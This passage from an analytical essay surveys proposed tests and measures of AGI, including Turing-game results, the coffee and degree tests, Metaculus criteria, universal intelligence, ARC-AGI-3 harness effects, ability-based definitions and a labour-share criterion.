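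The interrogators' habits explain much of this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their verdicts were among the most reliable when they were based on a witness not knowing something, so a machine that knows more than any person has to hide that knowledge. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain the results, because in every game the program has to seem more human than an actual human. But an interrogator who judges by style may prefer the program's style. Some chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude and they didn't expect that from an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness, and intelligence only indirectly.

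Machines have met the standard of Turing's forecast for longer. *Who are you?* describes a two-minute game with more than 1.5 million players, in which people talking to a bot recognised it only 60% of the time. GPT-4.5 without the persona also meets the forecast, since interrogators were right in 64% of its games, although it falls well short of an even match. ELIZA misses the forecast by only seven points.

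Later work has supported the result. The San Diego study appeared in *PNAS* in May 2026, and Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026) reports that GPT-5 also passed. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, a language and culture that the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. Judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. These results met the criterion the researchers had set beforehand, but with only 36 games, judges who are right 60% of the time in the long run could easily have produced the same record.

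Longer games with expert judges would be harder to pass. The computer scientist Andrew Ng goes further in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* and proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", in which the judge can design any experience and neither the machine nor the human subject knows of it in advance. This would restore the breadth Turing wanted, but it would also make the verdict depend heavily on the judge's imagination.

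### Coffee and a degree

In 2007 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, predicted that no robot would ever be able to make coffee in a house it had not seen before. Ben Goertzel and colleagues turned this into a test in 2012, and MIRI quotes their version. The robot has to go into an average American house, identify the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee. Goertzel and colleagues didn't specify how many houses it must succeed in, how long it may take or how many mistakes it may make.

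A robot that passed the test would have shown that it can explore, recognise things, plan and use its hands in a place nobody had prepared for it. It might still be a specialist, because a company could train it in ten thousand kitchens, much as Google mapped the roads for its early driverless cars, and it might be unable to do laundry. A paralysed physicist would fail the test, and so would any AI without a body, however capable.

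General-purpose models have improved quickly at controlling robots. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, describes the company's trials with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks, and people using it took 181 minutes to finish them. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one by itself in under ten minutes.

The coffee test requires many steps in a row in a place the robot has never seen, and even a robot that seldom fails at any one step may not complete them all. Suppose making coffee takes ten steps, the robot succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and it cannot recover from a mistake. It would then make coffee in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of houses. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again would do much better, and in an unfamiliar kitchen that ability may matter more than a slightly steadier grip.

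Goertzel also suggested the robot college student test, which a robot passes by enrolling at a university, attending classes as other students do and graduating. This tests far more than the coffee test does, because the robot would have to learn from lectures, organise its own work and get along with other students over several years. But the result would be hard to interpret if the robot used a language model already trained on the textbooks, because it might graduate without learning anything at the university. GPT-4, which had never attended a class, scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

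A capable machine could also fail for reasons unrelated to its intelligence, such as being refused admission. Many adults have general intelligence but no degree. Another problem is the test's length. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months, so a four-year degree would certify a system that its developer had replaced years earlier. If newer versions took over each year, it would be unclear which one had earned the degree. No robot is known to have earned a degree on Goertzel's terms.

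In a 2013 article for MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser listed the Turing test, the coffee test, the student test and Nils Nilsson's employment test in what seemed to be increasing order of difficulty. Machines did pass the Turing test first. But the written work for a degree now looks easier for a machine than making coffee, so the student test comes after the coffee test mainly because it requires a robot.

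### Eight tasks out of ten

A list of tasks is harder to pass with a single trick. Around the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, drew up ten tasks for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. The AGI Society reports that they would count success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

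An ordinary adult could do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning the basics of a new video game within hours. Only a professional could do others, such as writing a legal brief without inventing cases, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, or turning mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check. The last three tasks are writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy discovery.

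Three of the ten tasks involve a prize, so a system must complete at least one of them to reach eight. Hardly anyone could pass. Passing would therefore be impressive evidence of breadth, but a system with abilities as broad as most people's could still fail. The list has no physical tasks, so a system could also complete all ten and be unable to make coffee.

Any two systems that pass must both succeed at six or more of the same tasks, because each can fail at most two of the ten. A pass is therefore fairly informative about what a system can do. Some tasks are harder to judge than others, however. A computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but a jury has to decide what is "worthy of an Oscar", and juries already disagree about films made by people.

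Astra put OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check. This is some evidence on the proof task, but the task covers proofs in general, and the developer chose this one. Astra cannot be credited with discovering the proof, because a stronger model had found it. The bet runs for another year.

### Turning AGI into a question that must resolve

Forecasting sites need a yes-or-no test for AGI because they can score a prediction about it only if somebody eventually declares that it has arrived. Whoever writes a question therefore also writes resolution criteria, which state what has to happen, and the site's administrators apply them. On Metaculus, one of the largest such sites, nearly 2,000 people have forecast each of two questions about AGI.

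The easier one dates from January 2020, when Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for a single system that meets four conditions:

- It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots.
- It gets at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" is.
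- It scores as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using only images of the pages. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- It learns the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

In March 2026, Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reported a tally from a post by Stefan Schubert, which Wharton professor Ethan Mollick had repeated on social media. The tally credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the video game. However, the question requires a single system to pass all four tests, and the tally combines results from three. A newer model could presumably pass the tests its predecessors passed, but someone still has to demonstrate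 this.

The Turing condition isn't clearly met either. Metaculus administrators have interpreted the silver medal as requiring reasonably well-informed judges who try to unmask the machine, but Jones and Bergen used members of the public. An informed judge could ask both witnesses how to make a chemical weapon. The person would probably say they had no idea, while a commercial model's careful refusal might reveal that it is a machine. The model would then fail because of its safety training. The contest itself can no longer settle the matter, because it lapsed without awarding a silver medal. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous".

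The SAT condition has a different flaw. It depends partly on what was in the training data, and a developer who has collected much of the internet may not know how many old exams the data contains. Even if a model got every answer right, the administrators might not be able to tell whether it had met the condition.

*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), a harder question published seven months later, also set four conditions for a single system. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, in which the judges do their best to expose it as a machine. With a suitable robot body, it has to assemble a detailed model car from the instructions. It needs at least 75% in every subject of a large multiple-choice exam and 90% on average, and it has to solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

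Leading models had reached the 90% average by 2025, and programming is among their strongest skills. Even a perfect expert could fail the minimum score required in every subject, because if 30% of the official answers in a subject were wrong, the expert would score 70%. The two-hour conversation and the model car are probably the main obstacles, since the conversation is 24 times as long as the games in San Diego and the car requires fine work with small parts.

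In late October 2025 the median forecast was October 2027 for the easier question and June 2033 for the harder one. Around the middle of 2026, Metaculus showed September 2027 and November 2030. The forecast for the harder question had moved more than two and a half years earlier, while the easier one had moved by six weeks. The easier question may now depend less on how capable the models are than on when somebody tests the same system on an old video game and an adversarial chat, and whether the administrators accept the result.

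A system could also pass without being what forecasters meant by AGI. All the tasks in the easier question are short, so a system might complete every one and still be unable to keep an office job for a month. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* records a slang word, "rulescuck", for someone who loses an otherwise prescient bet on a technicality of this kind. A small play-money market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance that even the harder question is too weak at 76%. Its author will resolve it by whether they feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI, so the result will depend on the personal judgement that the detailed rules were supposed to replace.

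These problems also affect other forecasts. Metaculus users also predict conditions "five years after AGI", and the median forecast among 28 of them was that 39.7% of the US population would then be in work. If the five years begin when Barnett's question resolves, they could begin when a robot finishes building a model car, whereas the forecasters were presumably imagining machines that do people's jobs.

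### Astra and the historical tests

When the AGI Society reviewed the claims of September 2026, it compared Astra with the tests researchers had proposed over the years and noted that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". For the Turing Test and the Lovelace Test, the society's table lists only "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier OpenAI models. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by producing something its designers cannot explain through its design. At least two of the historical tests therefore had no result for Astra itself, and the society notes that other proposed dimensions of general intelligence "have not been directly evaluated" on it either.

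Earlier results are weaker evidence than they may appear. GPT-4o did slightly worse at the imitation game than a chatbot from the 1960s, so a more capable model isn't automatically better at it. Even if someone ran the Lovelace Test on Astra, the result would be little evidence of its abilities. Engineers can seldom explain in detail why a large neural network produced a particular sentence, so almost any model might pass, while a machine that its designers fully understood would fail however inventive it was.

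OpenAI published many scores with the launch. The AGI Society lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without a threshold for AGI, neither score counts as a pass or a failure.

### Moving goalposts

Many people in AI think critics abandon each test as soon as a machine passes it. According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" to exclude machines. Chess became less important to the discussion after Deep Blue's victory in 1997. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, it "barely made the news". The magazine's writer recalls a friend's argument that most people in 1995 would have called the intelligence of today's systems humanlike if they had seen them.

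According to MIRI, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1976 that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of ultra-intelligent machines. Anyone who agreed with him then, but saw little significance in Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997, should have explained why they no longer accepted the test.

Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. Chess had served as a proxy for general ability because it was easier to test, but the machine that passed the test plainly lacked that ability. Allen Newell and his colleagues had great faith in chess, yet they foresaw this possibility in 1958. They wrote that there might be a trick to playing it, something that was to thinking "as the wheel to the human leg".

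Much of the criticism of Turing's game is also decades old. Jones and Bergen trace the objection that human judges are too easily fooled back to 1964, and John Searle and Ned Block published their well-known criticisms in the early 1980s. People who repeat those objections now haven't moved the goalposts. The goalposts seem to move partly because the public hears from different critics at different times, and those who were satisfied have no reason to comment.

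Critics can also reasonably change their minds about a test without changing what they mean by "general". Suppose that 20 of 200 systems have general ability and that 18 of these would pass a certain test. If only 9 of the other 180 would pass, two-thirds of the systems that pass are general. If researchers then find that 108 of the 180 can pass by copying a teenager's typing, only one in seven of the systems that pass is general. The test has become worse evidence because people know more about how systems pass it. This justification fails if a critic cannot name any ability that the test was meant to reveal and that the machine lacks.

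Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* repeated a version of the charge in September 2026. It held that the industry had been extending the definition of AGI for a few years, and declared that Astra met the definition Forrester had published 13 months earlier. Forrester is a consultancy that sells advice on how to prepare for AGI, so it has an interest in the announcement, but its definition was in print before Astra existed. The list of ten tasks was also in print about 20 months before Astra existed, so Marcus was not extending the definition when he answered Huang by pointing to it. He and Forrester had set different standards in advance, and neither standard had to change when Astra was released.

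## Scores that measure general ability by degree

With a pass mark, a system that misses by one point fails just as a system that scores zero does. A score by degree shows the difference between them and lets people track progress from year to year, but someone has to decide how much each task counts. Researchers have done this in very different ways, from weighting every task a computer could simulate to picking a few dozen puzzle games.

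### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most ambitious measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever answers those actions with observations and rewards. An agent *π* has the score

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

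where the sum runs over every computable environment *μ*.

*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) gives simple environments more weight, much as the universal prior does for predictions. An environment with a five-bit program has a weight of 1/32, and one with a fifteen-bit program has 1/32,768. Raising *V* by 0.1 in the first environment adds more to the score than perfect play in a hundred environments like the second.

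Legg and Hutter chose this task distribution because it includes every computable task and is defined without reference to people. But much of the score comes from tasks nobody cares about, such as choosing between two buttons, one of which always gives a reward.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and finding *K*(*μ*) means ruling out every shorter program, including those that run forever. But an examiner can estimate the score by generating programs with coin tosses, which produce shorter programs more often, in roughly the right proportion. The examiner runs the agent in a few thousand of these environments, drops those that take too long, and averages the rewards. Legg and Joel Veness built a test of this kind in 2011. The AGI Society lists a related test, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which also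 generates its environments automatically and allows for agents that work at different speeds.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more formally on the reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. An agent that always presses the left button would score badly in most languages. But the language can be changed in two ways. First, a program consisting of a single 0 now simulates a world that gives a reward of ½ for the first press of the left button, ¼ for the second and so on, but gives no more rewards after any other move. Second, every old program still works, but needs ten 1s in front of it.

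The special world now has a complexity of one bit and a weight of ½. The left-pressing agent collects the full reward there, so it scores at least ½. All the other environments together have a weight of at most 1/1,024. An agent that makes any other first move therefore scores less than a thousandth, however well it plays chess or learns languages. If the special world rewards the right button instead, the left-pressing agent scores less than a thousandth.

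Jan Leike and Hutter proved the general result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). For any agent whose behaviour a program can compute, some reference machine gives a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also showed that an agent that has the maximum score under one machine's weights can score close to the minimum under another's. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped invent, is entirely subjective.

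The same change of language would have little effect on Solomonoff's predictor. Its total penalty would grow by at most about ten bits, however long the sequence, because the data soon outweigh a poor starting preference. Universal intelligence, however, is a sum with fixed weights, so later evidence can't correct them, and a ten-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

Legg and Hutter chose the tasks, but the weights depend on which language is picked. Excluding obviously rigged languages, such as the one with the special world, rules out only the worst cases. If a translator between two languages that aren't rigged takes 100 bits, the weight of a single environment can still differ by a factor of up to 2^100, and nobody has a neutral way to say which language is more natural.

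Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, traces the problem to the idea that intelligence belongs to software alone. Whether a program succeeds also depends on the machine that runs it and on the world it acts in, including the people who judge the result. He considers it pointless to make claims about the whole system based on the program alone. In 2026, this objection became a practical problem for anyone who wanted to score a language model on simple video games.

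### Skill-acquisition efficiency

The central distinction in François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) is between skill and intelligence. As Pfister and Jud explain in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a skill is a solution to a particular kind of problem, while intelligence is the process that creates skills. A chess program, for example, may play extremely well but be unable to create another skill.

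Chollet's measure is roughly an average of scores over a chosen range of tasks. The score for each task is its difficulty, meaning how far the learner had to go beyond what it had seen, divided by the sum of the learner's prior knowledge and experience. Suppose a task has a difficulty of 12 in some common unit, and two learners both start with 2 units of relevant knowledge. If one needs 4 units of experience to master the task and the other needs 22, the first scores 2 and the second scores 0.5, although they end up equally skilled.

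Bennett points out that Chollet's formula also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly either. Chollet's benchmark, ARC, is a practical substitute. Its designers try to hold prior knowledge constant, rather than measure it, by using only what they call core knowledge, such as simple geometry and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals.

In the first version, the solver saw a few pairs of coloured grids, worked out the rule that turned one grid of each pair into the other, and applied it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% around the end of 2024, at an estimated computing cost of $346,000. Pfister and Jud objected that these puzzles were all one narrow type of problem. A solver could try huge numbers of combinations of a small set of operations and check each one against the examples before answering. Outside mathematics and programming,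 people can seldom test an answer before committing to it.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) partly meets that objection, because the player has to act to learn anything, and every action counts against it. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

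The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, chose the task distribution. Its studio wrote the games, and the foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and at least two had to finish it. A level was acceptable only if random play would win it at most once in 10,000 attempts. The foundation kept 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are for testing commercial models and 55 are for its competition.

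Given that last rule, the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least one person could solve each game. This is much weaker than saying that a typical person could solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

The score compares the number of actions a system takes on a level with a human baseline, which is the number taken by a middling performer among the people who completed it. If the baseline is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, it earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. A cap limits the extra credit for beating the baseline. Within each game, the second level counts twice as much as the first,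 the third three times as much, and so on. Every game counts equally.

These choices can change how systems rank. In a game with five levels, a system that completes the first three in as many actions as a human and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A system that finishes the whole game in twice as many actions as a human scores (1/2)², or 25%. The second system would rank higher if the score measured only whether a system can finish the game. Squaring the ratio is a defensible way to penalise blind trial and error, but it depends on a judgement about what matters.

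### One model, two scores

When the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The harness is the software that shows a model each frame and passes back its moves.

The dispute about harnesses began when Sol's low score surprised OpenAI. Its researchers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, as it does in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

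According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But by the time Astra appeared, it had decided to publish results with and without such settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model choose which notes to carry forward, while the provider adapter harness uses the provider's methods for preserving reasoning and condensing long conversations.

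The results for recent models show how much this matters. The standard-harness scores, except Astra's in September, come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

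ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. If that figure comes from an adapter, Claude leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in one harness and trails it by two in the other.

The harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness, and the adapter run cost less. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. That comparison exaggerated the improvement in the model, because Astra's figure came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness.

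A language model's score, even the standard one, is always a score for the model combined with the software around it. The model cannot play until some software shows it the game, and rules for what to delete from its history and what to keep are equally part of the test. Bennett's point about the reference machine therefore also applies to the harness.

Some combinations still give better evidence of general ability than others. Before the launch, the foundation let outside researchers design harnesses around a few of its games. A harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with and without it. The foundation took this as evidence that such harnesses contain human insight into particular puzzles that doesn't carry over to others.

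*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's competition. Frieder compressed an open model to run on a single graphics processor and had it write confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts into files as it played. Frieder credits the result to many small design and training choices rather than any single one. The entry is impressive, but its score partly measures Frieder's understanding of ARC.

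The provider adapter helps in a different way. It contains no advice about the games, but gives the model a working memory, which every human tester also had. The 99.9% result is therefore more relevant to the claim that Astra, as people actually use it, can learn unfamiliar games efficiently. The standard score is better for comparing companies under the same conditions, though even that comparison favours models that take good notes. A report of Astra's ARC score is incomplete unless it names the harness, because the choice of harness changes the score by about 37 points.

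### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

For ARC Prize, AGI means being able to learn everything that people can learn, "as efficiently as a human can". A system with that ability should do well at these games, but doing well at them doesn't show that a system has it, because the games are a small sample of what people can learn. ARC Prize gives this as its main reason for caution. The games have fixed rules, the same move always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal, whereas much of the real world has none of these features. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) similarly predicted, on the day of the launch, that the model would have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks.

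The word "efficiently" also covers more than the test measures. Through the adapter, Astra at maximum effort took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. But it was more expensive than the human testers. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The score also leaves out the text and practice problems a model learned from before it saw the first frame, although Chollet's formula counts both prior knowledge and experience against a system.

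Part of that preparation may have been aimed at the test. The foundation suspects this happened with the earlier grid puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the code numbers that ARC uses, though nobody had given it the code. A developer can also generate millions of puzzles similar to those in a benchmark and train a model on them. To make this harder, the foundation keeps most of the ARC-AGI-3 games secret and deliberately made them unlike the public ones. I know of no evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on imitations, but nobody can tell from a score alone whether a system had trained on similar games.

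The foundation describes its benchmarks as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and replaces each one when models catch up. Chollet has described an end point for this process, although replacing each test once a system passes it can look like a way of never conceding. He says AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This condition could be met, though how convincing it is depends on how hard people have searched for such tasks. It also requires the tasks to stay easy for ordinary people. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 should arrive in early 2027 and will test invention, meaning tasks that require new ideas. If most people could never make the inventions it requires, it will measure something worthwhile, but not the gap between AI and ordinary people.

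### Ten abilities at ten points each

Another approach is to list the mind's abilities and test each one, since a single type of puzzle cannot cover them all. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from decades of data on how people's results in different mental tests correlate. Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points, so the total is a percentage.

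| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Psychologists supplied the categories for the task distribution, and Hendrycks and colleagues decided which ones to include, which tests to use and how much each should count. They have published scores for only these two models, and OpenAI has since replaced both.

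The profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 matched the reference adult in mathematics and in reading and writing, but scored zero on storing new memories. A long conversation left the model itself unchanged, whereas a new employee remembers what went wrong the day before.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, but no theory of the mind requires equal weights. If the three kinds of memory counted 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 44% instead of 57%. If each kind of memory counted 5%, it would score about 64%. The score also depends on how the abilities are divided. If storage and retrieval were one ability, as in some earlier versions of the theory, and the resulting nine abilities counted equally, GPT-5 would score 61%.

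An average also lets strength in one area make up for failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system unable to form long-term memories could score 90% and still be severely handicapped, like a person with amnesia. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), Fares Fourati proposed combining the same ten scores in ways that penalise uneven profiles more heavily. GPT-5 scored 24% on that measure.

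These criticisms damage the percentage more than the definition. A system counts as AGI only when it matches the adult in all ten abilities. Such a system scores 100% under any weights, and one that lacks an ability scores less than 100% as long as that ability has any weight. People who disagree about the weights can therefore still agree on when a system qualifies as AGI. They will disagree about how close it is, so a score of 57% does not show that a system is "more than halfway to AGI". The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models, and at that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029. But both models scored zero on storage, so the trend gives no basis for predicting when that gap will close.

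Whether the gap has already closed depends on what counts as the system. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs and searchable databases as workarounds that conceal a missing memory. Yet Frieder's agent kept its discoveries in files and used them later, even after the original conversation no longer fitted into the model's input. Similarly, a person with a poor memory can still do many jobs with a notebook. An employer would probably allow the notebook, but an examiner comparing minds would take it away. Like ARC, the definition needs a rule about what counts as the system, because two careful examiners with different rules could give the same model very different marks for storage.

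The human reference is also a problem because it is a composite adult who does well at everything on the list. A well-educated adult who has been deaf from birth would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but nobody would say that such a person lacks general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues could reasonably answer that a machine should have the full set of abilities because we want to compare it with people in general rather than with one person, but some people would then fall short of the standard for AGI.

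A deeper problem is that the theory describes how people differ from one another. Psychologists find its categories by looking for test scores that vary together, so an ability that nearly everyone has to the same degree doesn't show up in the data. Almost every adult can keep track of what they were asked to do that morning, so no intelligence test has a section on it. The ten abilities are still a sensible list of things to check, but a machine with a full score could still be poor at something that people never needed to test in each other.

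### Google DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, rates systems on levels from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" rather than by a single percentage. The levels compare a system with people who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with people who can write English. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody.

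A general system is assigned a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. Every result becomes a percentile, so there is no need to convert points on one test into points on another. But this method loses a lot of information. If 100 tasks count equally, a system at the median on 51 of them and hopeless at the other 49 is "Competent". A system at the 99th percentile on 49 tasks and the 45th on the other 51 is not, although most people would prefer to use it.

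In 2023 the levels framework was closer to a plan for a measure than a working measure, because it lacked both a task distribution and a method for establishing the human percentiles. Morris told Scientific American that working out the right tasks for comparing machines with people remained "an active area of research".

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a March 2026 paper by Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, lists ten cognitive abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking, such as a sense of when one is probably wrong. Executive functions include planning and resisting distraction. The paper recommends giving people and machines the same tasks and comparing each machine with the range of human results for each ability.

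DeepMind's list and the earlier one from Hendrycks and colleagues appeared about five months apart. Both have ten entries and draw on the science of the human mind, but they divide the mind differently. The earlier list has separate entries for mathematics, speed, and reading and writing, while DeepMind's instead has separate entries for attention, metacognition and social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues do test some social understanding as part of reasoning. A model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at detecting its own mistakes would look better on the earlier list. Neither group has made an error, because psychology limits which lists are reasonable but allows more than one.

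Another weakness of the levels is that they divide systems only into "narrow" and "general". Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that this division is too coarse. One program may play only Go, another may play Go, chess and shogi, a third may write almost any kind of software, and a fourth may handle most office work but no physical tasks. Using only two labels groups very different systems together and requires an arbitrary cutoff between narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead grade generality in steps, from a system built for a single task to one that covers the whole range of human cognitive tasks.

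That is an improvement, especially for a regulator who needs to treat the Go program and the software writer differently. But anyone who grades breadth has to count tasks, and it isn't clear whether chess and Go are two tasks or two versions of one. ARC-AGI-3 treated two of its own games as probably too similar to count separately if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. The same test might work for other tasks that a short program can solve. Nobody knows how to write such a program for nursing or running a school, so for most human work somebody still has to decide what counts as one task.

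## Defining AGI by the work that can be handed to machines

Employers and statistical offices already divide human work into jobs, count the hours and record the pay. A definition of AGI can use their list of jobs instead of a new list of mental abilities or puzzles. A labour-transfer technology is any technology to which people can hand over work they now do themselves. A washing machine, for example, is a labour-transfer technology for laundry only. Under the labour criterion, a system is AGI when the work people could hand over to it reaches a stated share of all human work.

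### The transferable share

For a given system, the transferable share is

*T* = Σ *wᵢ* × *dᵢ*,

where the sum runs over every task *i* on a list of human work. The weight *wᵢ* is the share of all work that the task took up at a chosen base date, measured in hours or in wages, so the weights add up to 1. The term *dᵢ* is 1 if the system can do the task at the stated quality and cost without human help, and 0 if it cannot. The system is AGI if *T* reaches a threshold stated beforehand, such as 0.9.

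Economists often model work as a set of tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) assumes that human work consists of "unchanging atomistic tasks" of differing complexity, and that machines can automate everything below a level of complexity that rises over time. The labour criterion requires only the list of tasks, since the tasks a machine can do can be added up even if it is good at complex ones and hopeless at simple ones.

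Suppose a small town does 1,000 hours of paid work a week, and somebody offers it a new AI system.

| Task | Hours | Can the system do it alone? | Cost compared with the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for the elderly | 300 | no | – |
| Building and repairs | 250 | no | – |
| Answering customers | 200 | yes | one tenth |
| Bookkeeping | 150 | no, a person must check the entries | one fifth |
| Writing software | 100 | yes | three times |

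If the machine may cost no more than the worker, only answering customers counts, and *T* is 0.20. If it may cost up to five times as much, writing software also counts, and *T* is 0.30. Bookkeeping scores zero under both rules, even if the system saves the bookkeepers most of their week. But if the list has separate entries for recording the figures (100 hours) and checking them (50 hours), the system can do the recording but not the checking. *T* then rises by 0.10 because the list has changed, although the machine and the town have not.

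### Nilsson's employment test

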